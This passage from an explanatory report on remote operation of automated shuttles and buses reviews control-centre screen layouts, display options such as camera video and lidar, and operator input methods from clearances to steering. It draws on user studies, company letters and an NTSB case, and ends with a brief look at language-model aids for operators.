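|---|---|---|
| Video (three screens) | Top row | Live camera images, with the view ahead always in the middle |
| Details | Second row, left | A vehicle's technical condition, position, timetable and cameras |
| Requests | Second row, centre | New requests, requests in progress, buttons for voice calls |
| Map | Second row, right | The whole fleet, or one vehicle and its surroundings |
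| Touchscreen | In the desk | Detailed map of the vehicle's immediate surroundings, for entering instructions |

### Why the screens are where they are

The layout draws on the SEEV model, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues use to predict where people look when they have several displays in front of them. The letters stand for four factors:

- Salience: how strongly something stands out, for example through its size or contrast.
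- Effort: how much work it takes to look there, such as turning the head. More effort makes a look less likely.
- Expectancy: how often the information there has changed in the past.
- Value: how much the information matters for the task.

Wickens calls scanning ideal when only expectancy and value determine where people look. In practice, salience and effort also affect where they look, so an operator may watch something bright and irrelevant in the middle of the desk and miss an important message at the edge. Designers can reduce this risk by putting the most valuable information where it takes the least effort to see and by making urgent changes stand out.

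Kettwich and colleagues use the model to justify the two central screens and the colour-coding. They don't use it to explain the other positions, but it fits most of them.

The front camera image and the list of requests are both in the middle, one above the other, so the operator can look between them without turning sideways. In normal operation, the view ahead extends across all three video screens. Three 24-inch monitors angled towards the operator fill about 125 degrees of vision from 70 centimetres away, compared with 42 degrees for one, so a wide camera image is much less squeezed. The operator can switch the left and right screens to other cameras, and the software can do this automatically when there is a disturbance. Automatic switching saves time, but each image needs a clear label because an operator who expects to see the pavement on the left-hand screen could misread a rear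 view that has just appeared there.

Vehicle details matter mainly once a request has arrived, so it is reasonable to place them at one side. The screen has sections for the vehicle's state, position and video. A green tick means that a subsystem is working normally, a yellow exclamation mark that it has a single disturbance, and a red cross that it has failed completely. The colours are meant to make faults stand out, but a screen full of green ticks is colourful even when nothing is wrong. After testing the clickable prototype, the researchers recommended using colour only for malfunctions.

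The map, on the other side, shows each shuttle as a numbered arrow pointing in its direction of travel. The constantly moving arrows attract attention, but they have little value for a remote operator while the shuttles are running normally. A dispatcher would probably want the map in the middle.

The touchscreen is within easy reach, but the operator has to look down at it, away from the video. This is acceptable while the bus is standing still, though a remote driver could not work this way.

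### The puddle on seven screens

When the shuttle stops at the puddle, the message "Detection situation unclear" appears among the incoming requests, with the shuttle's number and position. The operator clicks "Accept", and the request moves to the list of current tasks with the status "active". In the click-dummy, this list also named the operator handling each request. Two of the twelve control-centre professionals who tried the click-dummy said they liked how the system distributed tasks, because accepting a task makes clear who is responsible for it.

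The operator then clicks "Details", which opens a window with more information and switches the other screens to the same shuttle. The video screens show its cameras, the details screen shows its condition, and the map centres on its position. The operator doesn't have to find the shuttle on each screen separately, which saves effort in Wickens's sense and makes it less likely that they will clear one shuttle while looking at another's video.

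The details screen shows the operator whether the sensors are working. If they are, the cause is probably in the street, so the operator studies the video and finds that the shape on the road is the reflection of a building. The operator confirms in the window that the vehicle can proceed, then goes through a checklist of prerequisites in a second window. The status changes to "completed", the software makes an entry in the operating log, and the shuttle resumes its trip.

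Three of the professionals had asked for a single click to accept a request and open it, and Kettwich and colleagues endorsed the idea. The later workplace still has two clicks. Combining them would save operators a second or so on every request.

### What the checklist prevents

In the click-dummy, the operator can click "Give Clearance" only after ticking every box. This prevents accidental clearances and helps an operator who has answered the main question correctly but forgotten another. For example, an operator who is pleased to have recognised the reflection might not notice that a pedestrian has stopped in front of the shuttle to look at it.

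A checklist is much less useful against a wrong judgement. An operator who mistakes a real obstacle for a reflection will tick "path clear" and believe it. Operators may also start ticking every box without looking after they have seen many harmless puddles.

In Schrank and colleagues' study, participants took 7.1 seconds on average to accept the puddle request and another 33.4 seconds to complete it when they had no second task. Those 33.4 seconds included reading the details and studying the video as well as completing the checklist, which the researchers did not time separately. If the checklist took ten seconds, a control centre with 100 such requests a day would spend less than 17 minutes a day on checklists, which is worthwhile if operators actually read them.

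The professionals rated the checklist window 4.17 out of 5 for usefulness, which is high but still the lowest rating of any feature on the requests screen. Three of them wanted the checks to be faster, customisable or placed directly after the step they concern, and Kettwich and colleagues adopted the last suggestion. It would also help if the software ticked whatever the vehicle can measure, such as whether the doors are closed, and left the operator only the questions that require looking at the street.

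Oddly, the steps that Schrank and colleagues list for their other two tasks include no checklist. In one of these tasks, the operator plots a path around a parked vehicle through the oncoming lane and then only has to confirm that the path is usable. A forgotten check could do more harm in this task than in the one with the puddle.

### What assistance and driving each require

A remote driver and a remote assistant need much, but not all, of the same information. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich had nine experts rate 57 possible pieces of information for the two tasks (*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*).

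They then designed two clickable mock-ups. One always shows the same information, while the other shows only what the operator needs in the current phase, such as assessing the scene or handing the vehicle back. In an online test with 36 people, both received good usability ratings, but the reduced version's ratings were significantly higher, and people completed the task faster with it. However, everyone tried the reduced version second, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

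The following division applies Shi and colleagues' distinction between assisting and driving. It is based on what each task involves, not on the nine experts' ratings.

| Information | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the surroundings | Yes | Yes, without interruption |
| Position, route and technical faults | Yes | Yes |
| Who currently controls the vehicle | Yes | Yes |
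| Passengers on board | Yes | Yes |
| What the vehicle has detected and why it stopped | Yes | Mainly when taking over |
| Manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes | Yes | No |
| Whether the vehicle has accepted an instruction | Yes | No |
| Speed, steering angle and predicted path | Hardly | Yes |
| Delay of the video and commands | Hardly | Yes |

The remote assistant mostly needs to know what the vehicle's software has determined, while the remote driver needs to know how the vehicle is moving. A workstation for both tasks could keep the first four rows visible and change the rest when the operator switches tasks.

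Companies have also designed displays around the vehicle's interpretation of the scene. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer, 2024) describes the displays of three robotaxi developers, Cruise, Motional and Zoox. Each showed several video images alongside a simplified drawing of the road and the objects the vehicle had recognised. Colours marked the vehicle's planned path and whatever was blocking it, and Motional's drawing included the traffic lights.

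At the puddle, such a drawing would show a solid object in the road where the video shows only water, so the operator could see what the software had got wrong. With the video alone, they would first have to guess which part of the street had made the shuttle stop.

Passenger information is specific to public transport. Four of the twelve professionals said the display lacked the number of people on board, more than named any other missing information. When a bus breaks down, the control centre needs this number to decide how large a replacement to send.

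### Camera video or a view from above?

A camera image shows what objects are, but not exactly how far away they are. A bird's-eye view, drawn from sensor data as if from above the vehicle, shows distances well but may not show what objects look like. Many of these views use lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces and produces a cloud of points.

Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, compared the two with a car-sized electric vehicle. Eighteen people, mostly students with little or no experience of remote operation, drove it remotely around a course about 40 metres long in a car park. They had to park between cones, make a tight turn, steer through a chicane and stop at a line. Each participant drove three laps, one with each display, and the researchers varied the order.

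The first display showed video from a front camera and two side cameras. The second showed only lidar points, seen at an angle from seven metres above the vehicle. The third, which the researchers call fused, put the front video next to a lidar view from directly overhead, without merging the two. All three displays included a predicted path based on the steering angle.

| Average result | Camera | Lidar | Camera and lidar |
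|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Usability (SUS, 0 to 100, high is good) | 64.7 | 51.1 | 77.9 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, here 0 to 100, low is good) | 42.7 | 48.0 | 34.6 |
| Time per lap | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
| Collisions per lap | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |

The combined display was significantly more usable than either lidar alone or ordinary camera video. Drivers also had significantly less workload and were significantly faster with it than with lidar alone. Compared with camera video, there were no significant differences in workload, time or collisions.

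Drivers hit slightly more obstacles with the combined display than with the cameras alone, so the results don't support Kuczma and colleagues' conclusion that the combined display "maximizes safety margins". The researchers also removed extreme values, about 7% of the data, before comparing the displays. This makes the averages steadier, but the worst drives matter most for safety.

The stopping distances are more promising. People stopped about 17 centimetres closer to the line with either lidar view than with video alone, although the researchers do not report this difference as significant. Knowing exactly where the front of the vehicle is would be even more useful in a full-size bus.

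The experiment's strength is that people drove a real vehicle. Kuczma and colleagues point out that most tests of such displays have used mock-ups, simulators or models. The Munich researchers' online test is one example. Their later comparison of interfaces, with 45 participants, used a vehicle at one-tenth scale and combined video with a three-dimensional map. A model car has much less inertia than a real one, so a display that suits it may not suit a bus.

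The conditions were still easy. The operators sat in the same car park as the vehicle, the video link added no more than 25 milliseconds of delay, and the weather and light were good.

Boker and Lanir, whom Kuczma and colleagues cite, found in an earlier online study with 150 people that a bird's-eye view sometimes made important features harder to notice. Kuczma and colleagues present their own result as a challenge to this finding, but their participants drove, while Boker and Lanir's only watched. The poor results for lidar alone also fit the earlier finding quite well. A remote assistant judging a scene before giving clearance is more like a watcher than a driver, so the earlier study may be the better guide for remote assistants.

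A view from above therefore makes most sense as an addition to the video. It would help most when an operator wants to know whether a bus will fit past a van, and less with the puddle. Kuczma and colleagues filtered out ground-level points to avoid overloading the drivers, but such a filter could also hide a low object in the road. The touchscreen in DLR's workplace already shows a map of the shuttle's surroundings, so lidar measurements could go there without an eighth screen.

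### Marking hazards on the video

Another approach is to draw on top of the unaltered video. Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner tested this for remotely driven automated shuttles in *Evaluation of different HMIs to improve operator hazard perception and user experience*. Additional warning signs and boxes around hazards made the hazards easier for drivers to recognise. Schrank and colleagues also recommend such visual aids for DLR's video screens, to draw attention to road users the shuttle is likely to meet.

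Such markings may be wrong, because they usually come from the vehicle's own software, which has requested help because it could not interpret the scene reliably. At the puddle, it would draw a box around the reflection and might label it "obstacle". The box would show the operator where to look, but the label would suggest the wrong answer. "Unidentified object" would be a better label. Failing to mark a real hazard is more dangerous, because an operator used to the boxes may assume that anything without one is harmless.

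Augmented displays are more appealing in bad weather, when the operator sees less on plain video, but they are also less reliable then. Lidar supplies its own light, so it can fill some of the gaps that darkness and glare leave in a camera image. Heavy rain, fog and snow can disturb lidar too, so boxes may disappear when visibility is worst. Results from a dry car park cannot show how well operators would cope with this. Until someone has tested such displays in rain or snow, an operator who cannot recognise the road on the plain video should not give clearance based on the markings. The display should also show which sensors are impaired, so that the operator does not assume the road is clear because no obstacles appear on the screen.

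If slush or dirt covers both the cameras and the sensors, no display will help. Kettwich and colleagues suggest using roadside sensors as a second source of information or sending someone to clean the vehicle.

### How much is too much?

The professionals who tried the click-dummy asked for more information: passenger numbers, street names with house numbers, cameras they could turn or zoom, and a view of the vehicle from outside. Three of them also wanted the screens to show only relevant information and present it clearly.

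The participants disagreed about the screens. Four liked how the information was divided among several monitors, two thought there should be no more than five monitors, and two would have put all the video on one. Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran the study by video conference, and the participants saw all seven screens as images on a computer. They could therefore judge whether the arrangement was logical, but not how tiring it would be to keep turning their heads.

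Adding screens reduces the clutter on each one but, in Wickens's terms, increases the effort of looking at them all. Removing screens has the opposite effect, and operators may have to open menus to find what they need. It is better to show information only when it is relevant. DLR's workplace partly does this by switching its screens to the right vehicle when the operator opens a request. The reduced display from Munich takes this further.

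Kuczma and colleagues report that the developers of remote-operation software for the research vehicle EDGAR recommend a fixed interface, rather than one that keeps changing, to avoid overloading the operator. People find information faster when it is always in the same place, which is the expectancy factor in SEEV. The two approaches are compatible if each kind of information has a permanent position and the software only shows or hides it. The button for stopping a vehicle should never move or disappear.

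### Alarms and sound

When several requests arrive together, the operator has to see which is most urgent. Three professionals said a colour-coded order of priority was missing, and gave it the highest possible rating for importance. One of them said passengers' emergency calls should come first. Three wanted new requests to stand out visually, and two wanted a sound to signal them.

Kettwich and colleagues propose a visual signal for every new request and a sound only for those with top priority. They argue that a sound for every request would create too many alarms and distract co-workers in the same room. They also want colours that people with impaired colour vision can tell apart. The details screen already partly meets this need, because its tick, exclamation mark and cross have different shapes.

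This is a sensible compromise, but an operator who is looking down at the touchscreen or talking to a passenger may not see a silent request on another screen. The software could play a quiet sound if nobody has accepted a request after, say, 20 seconds, and then alert a second person. Participants in Schrank and colleagues' study took only about seven seconds to accept a request, but they knew one was coming.

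When a dispatcher moves a request up the queue, for example because the stopped bus is blocking an ambulance, the operator's screen has to make this change as noticeable as a new alarm. If a network failure stops ten buses at once, a single alarm listing the affected buses would be enough, and would leave the operator free to decide whom to call.

### Showing who is in control

The status on DLR's requests screen describes the operator's task. "Active" means that someone is working on the request, and "completed" means that they have finished. Neither status shows whether the shuttle is moving, waiting for an instruction or carrying one out.

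A shuttle may receive clearance and still not move, because in DLR's design the operator cannot overrule the vehicle's own safety functions. An operator who sees "completed" and turns to the next request would then leave passengers stranded without realising it. The task should remain open until the shuttle reports that it has passed the puddle, which would also remind the operator to keep watching the video.

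The vehicle's mode needs its own display next to the front camera image, where the operator is already looking. A few plain words would be enough: "driving itself", "waiting for clearance", "following your path", "you are driving". Colour can support the words but should not replace them. The software should take the mode from the vehicle's latest report, not from the last button the operator pressed. If the connection fails, the display should show how old that report is, because a bus that was waiting ten seconds ago may have moved since.

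## How can the operator tell the vehicle what to do?

An operator who has worked out why a bus stopped can respond in several ways, from answering a question to steering the bus remotely. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts most of these responses by the part of the driving software they support or replace. In the table, the operator's share of the work grows from top to bottom.

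| Form of input | What the operator sends | What the vehicle still does | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | A fact about the scene | Plans, checks and drives | The answer is wrong or the question ambiguous |
| Clearance | Permission for a proposed manoeuvre | Checks that the way is free, then drives | The operator overlooks a flaw in the proposal |
| Choice of path | One of several proposed paths | Refines the path, avoids obstacles | No proposal is suitable |
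| Named command | A manoeuvre, such as "bypass from left" | Plans the path and speed, checks for obstacles | Operator and software interpret the command differently |
| Waypoints | Points on a map or camera image | Plans a path along them, avoids obstacles | Points are badly placed, or the bus keeps stopping for new ones |
| Drawn path | A complete path, often with speeds | Follows the path | The scene changes on the way |
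| Steering | Continuous steering and speed commands | Nothing, or only prevents collisions | Delay, or loss of the connection |

### From an answer to the steering wheel

A wrong answer to a vehicle's question can set the vehicle moving, even though the operator doesn't choose the manoeuvre. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes how this happened with a Waymo robotaxi in Austin. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus, and then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the robotaxi drove past.

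The question combines two facts, so "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would at least have shown which fact the agent had got wrong.

An operator can also correct the vehicle's picture of its surroundings, which researchers call perception modification. The vehicle sends a map and a list of detected objects. The operator compares them with the video, draws a polygon around the doubtful object and marks the area as free space or an obstacle. At the puddle, this would correct the mistake itself and leave the driving to the shuttle. However, if the operator marks a real obstacle as free space, the shuttle may no longer brake for it.

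A clearance is quick, but it only helps if the vehicle can propose a sensible plan. In letters to Senator Markey, Aurora (2026) and several other companies describe what their remote staff may do. May Mobility's staff can approve a driving choice that the vehicle proposes or suggest another, which the vehicle can reject, adjust or delay.

Offering a choice of paths gives the operator more say. In the version Majstorović and colleagues describe, the software maps the free space and generates many possible paths through it, favouring smooth ones that do not cross lane markings. It groups similar paths and offers the best of each group. After the operator chooses one, the software smooths it further and moves it away from obstacles. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) points out that the method depends so closely on the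 vehicle's planning software that it is hard to transfer to other vehicles. A control centre with two makes of bus might therefore need two versions of the method.

Waypoints work even if the software has found no path of its own. The operator clicks points on a map or camera image, and the vehicle plans a path along them but may deviate from it to avoid obstacles. If the operator can see only a short stretch ahead, the vehicle may have to stop at the end of it and wait for more points.

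When the operator draws a path, they do all the planning, and in the basic version the vehicle only follows the line. In an early system, the operator drew segments a few metres long, and the vehicle stopped at the end of each unless another had arrived. *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) calls having to keep supplying segments a significant drawback. Drawing a longer path with a mouse avoids this, but a longer path is more likely to be out of date before the vehicle reaches the end. Majstorović and colleagues class drawing a path as remote driving, while others class it as assistance if the vehicle still avoids collisions itself.

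Finally, the operator can steer the vehicle. In a variant called shared control, the software overrides any command that would cause a collision or take the vehicle off the road. This helps only if the software recognises obstacles correctly. In the puddle example, it would treat the reflection as an obstacle and stop the operator from driving through the puddle.

Waymo's remote staff outside the United States work with a median one-way delay of about 250 milliseconds, which is acceptable for answering questions but would make steering difficult.

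### What eight experts preferred

Brecht and colleagues had eight experts from research and industry watch simulations of five situations and rate six forms of input. The table ranks the forms of input, with 1 as the best. The columns cover all five situations, except the last, which covers only the one where a parked vehicle blocks the lane beside a solid centre line.

| Form of input | Time needed | Risk from a wrong input | Coping with a poor network | Controllability | Mental demand | Blocked lane |
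|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perception modification | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice of path | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Waypoints | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Drawn path | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Shared control | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Direct steering | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The forms that require the least from the operator also give the least control, partly because the operator generally can't change a decision after sending it. The experts ranked shared control first overall because it works in the widest range of situations. Brecht and colleagues recommend combining shared control with perception modification and a choice of paths.

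The experts gave these opinions without operating the systems during the workshop. The ranking for time also rests on the doubtful assumption that an operator using perception modification or choice of path could disconnect as soon as they had sent the input. An operator who has to watch until the bus is past the obstacle would save less time.

It is also odd that perception modification ranks joint first for the blocked lane, because the parked vehicle is real. The operator would presumably have to mark the road beyond the solid line as drivable, which would in effect permit the vehicle to break a traffic rule. An accident investigator should be able to tell from the records that the operator gave this permission.

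### A vocabulary from 17 operators

A named command such as "bypass from left" falls between choosing a path and placing waypoints. In *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Tener and Lanir asked 17 people which commands they would want. Thirteen had extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles, and three developed remote-operation systems together with operators. Seven gained most of their experience in the army, and six worked for companies that focused mainly on driverless shuttles and buses.

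The participants watched videos of nine simulated situations, each 30 to 60 seconds long, and heard a description of a tenth, a flat tyre. The videos included a fallen tree, a police officer redirecting traffic, an unwell passenger and a junction with heavy traffic. For each situation, the researchers asked which high-level commands the participants would use, what they would want to see on the screen and what else they could do.

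Tener and Lanir then merged answers that meant the same, such as "continue" and "go ahead", and dropped commands that came up fewer than three times. This gave them a list of commands for each situation, ranked by popularity. "Continue" was the most common suggestion for a street covered with tiles, where nothing blocked the way, and "bypass from right" was the most common for the fallen tree. When lane markings disappeared, participants suggested "snap to the right" or choosing between the orange and white lines.

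Across all the situations, the researchers sorted the commands into six categories. The totals below are the sums of their counts for individual commands.

| Category | Mentions | Examples, with their own counts |
|---|---:|---|
| Communication | 206 | Contact a third party (39), contact passenger (38), honk (19) |
| Route | 167 | Reroute (45), pull over (41), bypass (39), plot a route (17) |
| Pace | 104 | Continue (51), progress slowly (19), stop and wait (12) |
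| Other driving modes | 89 | Take manual control (72), change driving mode (12) |
| Operator's view | 20 | Zoom or switch cameras (16) |
| Position in or between lanes | 17 | Snap to the right or left (10) |

A third of the mentions concern communication, so a command menu that contains only manoeuvres omits much of the operator's work. But the most frequent single command was to take manual control. If each participant named it at most once per situation, they wanted to drive in 72 of 170 cases (42%), which is a high share for a study intended to make driving unnecessary. Some may have preferred what they already knew, since many had operated vehicles with a steering wheel.

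The rule for dropping rare commands keeps the list short, but a command that few people suggest may be the only one that works in an unusual situation. For example, only two participants suggested a cautious driving mode for the tile-covered street, although this seems a sensible way to cross an unfamiliar surface.

Seven of the participants later reviewed draft screens for three of the situations. Most considered the commands sufficient, but five did not want to use "continue" in front of the fallen tree, and five preferred to drive manually at the busy junction. They also wanted a way to pass a case to a colleague, which the screens lacked.

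### Menus that follow the situation

An operator with about 30 commands to choose from needs help finding the right one. Tener and Lanir's solution is a context-dependent menu. The vehicle reports why it has stopped, and the software displays the commands suited to that reason, starting with those that participants named most often. The other commands are in a second tab, and buttons for common actions, such as talking to passengers, are always visible.

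Selecting a command usually starts a short dialogue. In *Guiding, not Driving*, choosing "reroute" brings up "find alternative route", "cancel" and "confirm". The operator picks one of the suggested routes or places points on a map, then confirms. Coloured messages show when the vehicle needs a decision, is carrying out a command or has finished. The operator can also select an object in the scene and label it as free space, a static object or a moving one.

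The dialogue lets the operator correct a misunderstanding before the bus moves. But it takes time, and some operators who tried the interface complained of too many confirmation buttons. A sensible compromise would be to require confirmation before the bus leaves its lane or changes its route, but not before it stops.

### The touchscreen test

Tener and Lanir built this interface as a clickable prototype with 175 screens. Fourteen people tested it by video conference in sessions averaging 90 minutes. Twelve had extensive experience of remote operation, and two had helped develop remote operation systems. They worked through three situations (police blocking the road, a busy junction and a static obstacle), solving each with several commands while thinking aloud.

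The researchers measured usability with the PSSUQ, on which 1 is the best score here and 7 the worst.

| PSSUQ result | Prototype | Average of 21 earlier studies of various systems |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overall | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| Usefulness | 2.36 | 2.80 |
| Quality of information | 3.46 | 3.02 |
| Quality of interface | 2.71 | 2.49 |

The operators rated the system's usefulness above average, its information and interface somewhat below average, and the system overall about average. On an acceptance scale from −2 to 2, where 2 is best, they gave it 0.89 for usefulness and 1.05 for satisfaction.

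The test recorded what operators misunderstood, but not how often they gave wrong commands. Eleven operators took the microphone symbol for a mute button, and five thought the horn symbol would switch on an external microphone. Eleven did not understand that a red wall drawn in front of the vehicle meant it had stopped. More worryingly, several did not recognise the stop button. They suggested a larger one labelled "STOP", and two also wanted a physical button.

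Operators also complained about missing information. They wanted to control the cameras, see the map at all times and know how a new route would change the arrival time. For a bus, the display showing this change should also list the stops the new route would miss. Three operators worried that the view from behind and above the vehicle, familiar from driving games, might lead staff to take the work less seriously.

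The main design advice in *Guiding, not Driving* is to suggest only commands that can resolve the situation. A U-turn at a busy junction, for instance, would avoid the problem but take the vehicle off its route, so the interface should not suggest it. The paper also recommends distinguishing commands that hand a whole manoeuvre to the vehicle from those that take effect at once. Its other recommendations are to show important information on the video itself and to make it easy to switch to remote driving.

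All but one of the operators thought that guiding a vehicle by commands was realistic and desirable. However, one remark about the busy junction appears almost word for word in both this study and the 2024 one, so at least one person probably took part in both. The prototype was also a series of still images with only certain areas clickable, and it had hardly any error handling. The test therefore provides little evidence of how operators would recover from a wrong command in moving traffic.

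### Choosing, clicking or drawing a path

In a more realistic test, *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving a vehicle a path. The 23 participants, who were 18 to 28 years old and had no experience of remote operation, guided simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks.

Each vehicle had to cover 600 metres, and the simulation had already planned the first 200. Participants saw the road from above. They chose one of up to three proposed paths, placed waypoints, or drew a line with the mouse. One, two, three or four vehicles requested help at the same moment, and participants had 120 seconds to deal with all of them. Everyone tried all twelve combinations of input method and number of vehicles, in varying order.

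| Average result (low is good except for usability) | Choosing a path | Waypoints | Drawing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 20-point scale) | 6.06 | 7.95 | 9.74 |
| Usability (SUS, 0 to 100) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
| Usefulness | 0.48 | 0.87 | 1.27 |
| Satisfaction | −1.20 | −0.52 | −0.01 |
| Deviation from the lane centre, added up over time | 290 | 471 | 570 |

Choosing a path was significantly better than both alternatives on every measure in the table, and participants clearly preferred it. They missed the most requests when drawing a path, especially with four vehicles. Colley and colleagues measured neglected time, which is how long a vehicle needed input before the participant attended to it, rather than the time per request. Neglected time was always shortest when participants chose a path and longest when they drew one.

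Proposed paths have an advantage partly because they require fewer inputs. At the initial zoom level, a participant needed at least three path choices per vehicle, compared with seven inputs for waypoints and ten for drawing. The deviation measure also favours proposed paths because they normally follow the lanes.

The paper is inconsistent about satisfaction. In the summary, satisfaction is lower with choosing a path, but according to the results section lower scores are better, which makes choosing a path the most satisfying method. That fits the participants' ranking. On the same scale, participants were less satisfied with two simultaneous requests (0.47) than with one (−0.86), so the paper's conclusion that satisfaction was highest with two does not hold. Workload rose steadily, from 5.50 with one request to 9.54 with four, which matters for staffing.

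The main limitation is that the software always offered at least one good path. In a similar situation, where the vehicle could not detect the lanes at roadworks missing from its map, Brecht and colleagues' experts ranked waypoints above choosing a path. The two results are compatible, because choosing a path is easier when the vehicle has interpreted the roadworks correctly, and waypoints are more useful when it hasn't. Colley and colleagues accordingly recommend proposed paths as the default and waypoints as the alternative.

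The results also show how easily people overlook a function. One participant asked for the option of driving backwards, which had been available throughout.

### A van in the bus lane

Suppose a delivery van two metres wide has parked against the kerb in a bus lane 3.25 metres wide. A solid line separates the bus lane from the other traffic on its left. A bus 2.55 metres wide has to extend 1.8 metres into the next lane to pass the van with a gap of half a metre.

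With a **clearance**, the bus stops and proposes crossing the line to pass the van. The operator checks that the van is parked and not the last vehicle in a queue, and that no cyclist is coming up beside the bus. The operator then clears the manoeuvre, and the bus passes when there is a gap in the traffic. If the van's driver is already climbing back in, it is better to wait.

The bus might not propose this manoeuvre, for instance because its software avoids paths that cross lane markings. The operator can then send **"bypass from left"**, which tells the bus to carry out the manoeuvre and permits it to cross the line. The bus plans the path. The command does not specify how far left the bus may go or how soon it should return to its lane, so the screen should show the planned path before the operator confirms it.

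**Waypoints** make sense if the bus needs an unusual path, perhaps because the van's driver is unloading on the traffic side. The operator might place one point where the bus should leave its lane, two beside the van and one back in the lane. The vehicle's software has to check that the whole bus fits, since the rear wheels cut the corner. If a point is too close to the van, the software should move the path or prompt the operator for a new point, and show which it has done.

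In **remote driving**, the operator steers the bus around the van. At 10 km/h, with a total delay of 0.25 seconds, the bus travels another 0.7 metres before a braking command takes effect. If the connection fails partway through, the bus stops across two lanes. The advantage is that the operator can keep adjusting, for example if other drivers refuse to let the bus in. One of the experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* stressed that the vehicle must indicate when it can drive itself again, because otherwise the operator may drive longer than necessary.

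For most vans, a clearance should be enough. An operator who tries these options in order gives up no more of the vehicle's help than necessary.

People on the street also need to know what the bus is about to do. In *You, Me, and the AV*, Tener, Lanir and Boker suggest that the operator could say "Bypassing from Left" over a loudspeaker and that the vehicle could project its planned path onto the road. They propose this for future research and have not tested it. A spoken warning seems useful for a cyclist beside the bus, but a projected path could mislead people if the vehicle then changes course.

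### When the menu does not fit

A command interface suits the example of the van because the automated vehicle can recognise what is blocking it. *Guiding, not Driving* assumes that vehicles can usually do this, but many requests for help arise because the software has misunderstood the scene.

At the puddle, the shuttle reports a reflection as an obstacle. A menu based on that report would list "bypass" first, as it does for the fallen tree, although the right command is "continue". An operator in a hurry might then send the shuttle into the oncoming lane unnecessarily. The menu should therefore have the operator identify the object before it suggests a manoeuvre, at least when the software's classification is uncertain.

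The vocabulary has gaps too. The simulator could not show a deep puddle or a police officer's hand signals, so nobody suggested commands for them. The list also has no door commands. Tesla's remote staff can lock and unlock doors, restart systems and move the vehicle a short distance forwards or backwards. A bus operator would also need commands for the ramp.

A fixed list may also become outdated. In 2022, unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions. The company says this share is now about 6% because its vehicles have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. A bus company should therefore check regularly which commands its operators use and when they give up on commands and drive the vehicle themselves.

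Some commands are ambiguous even when they suit the situation. Several operators could not tell whether "progress slowly" meant that the vehicle would creep forward until someone stopped it or move a fixed distance. They suggested a separate command for each, or a button that moves the vehicle only while the operator holds it down. Holding a button would bring back the problem of delay, so a fixed distance shown on the video is safer. "Gap keep", which makes the vehicle follow another at a set distance, can fail because the other vehicle may drive away before the operator has selected it.

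Tener and Lanir expect commands to save time, reduce workload and make remote operation safer, but acknowledge that nobody has yet proved this. Sending a command is quicker than steering the vehicle remotely around a van, but if the operator then has to watch the whole manoeuvre, the total time may not be much shorter.

### Should the vehicle be able to refuse?

German law requires the vehicle to reject an instruction that would endanger people. The American companies that wrote to Markey describe similar safeguards. Motional's vehicles check their surroundings again as they carry out an instruction, and will not proceed if they detect an object in the planned path. In one of Waymo's examples, a robotaxi delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

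*Guiding, not Driving* proposes that the operator should be able to overrule the vehicle if the constraint is logical, such as a solid line or a shadow, but not if there is a physical obstacle, such as a wall or a deep puddle. This is reasonable in principle, but it assumes that someone has already determined whether the obstacle is real, and the vehicle may have requested help because it could not.

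Letting the vehicle reject instructions therefore protects best against dangers it detects clearly, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of it. It protects much less when the operator gives a wrong answer to a question from the vehicle, as in the school bus case. If an answer could send the vehicle past children or into oncoming traffic, the control centre could have a second person confirm it.

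A bus that rejects every instruction because it detects an obstacle that isn't there stays in the road, where it may block an ambulance. Tesla allows its remote staff to take direct control as a last resort. They can do so only once the vehicle has stopped, and its software limits the speed to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph but, as of its February 2026 letter to Markey, had used it only in training. Low speed makes mistakes less dangerous, but a full-size bus can still injure someone at walking pace.

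The screen also has to show whether the vehicle has rejected an instruction or is only delayed in carrying it out. With a message such as "waiting for cyclist", the operator knows to wait rather than switch to driving.

### Talking to the vehicle

Language models could let operators give instructions in ordinary sentences. The survey *Image Segmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that an operator might mark a safe route on the screen and tell the vehicle to take it, or point out some pedestrians and ask about their behaviour. Software in the vehicle would connect the words with the marked part of the scene. The survey does not report a test of this idea with remote operators.

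*FleetAgent* (2026) uses a language model to analyse compact messages from the vehicles, explain difficult situations to the operator and rate how urgently each vehicle needs attention. The model does not turn the operator's words into driving commands, so an error could send the operator to the wrong bus first but would not set a bus moving.

Speech would let operators keep their eyes on the video and describe situations that the menu has no command for. But the software would have to identify which object the operator means by "Go around it on the left", and in a room with several operators the microphone might pick up a colleague's voice. A cautious design would translate each sentence into a known command or a path, display the result on the video and wait for the operator to confirm it with a button.

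## How well do people work with the workplaces tested so far?

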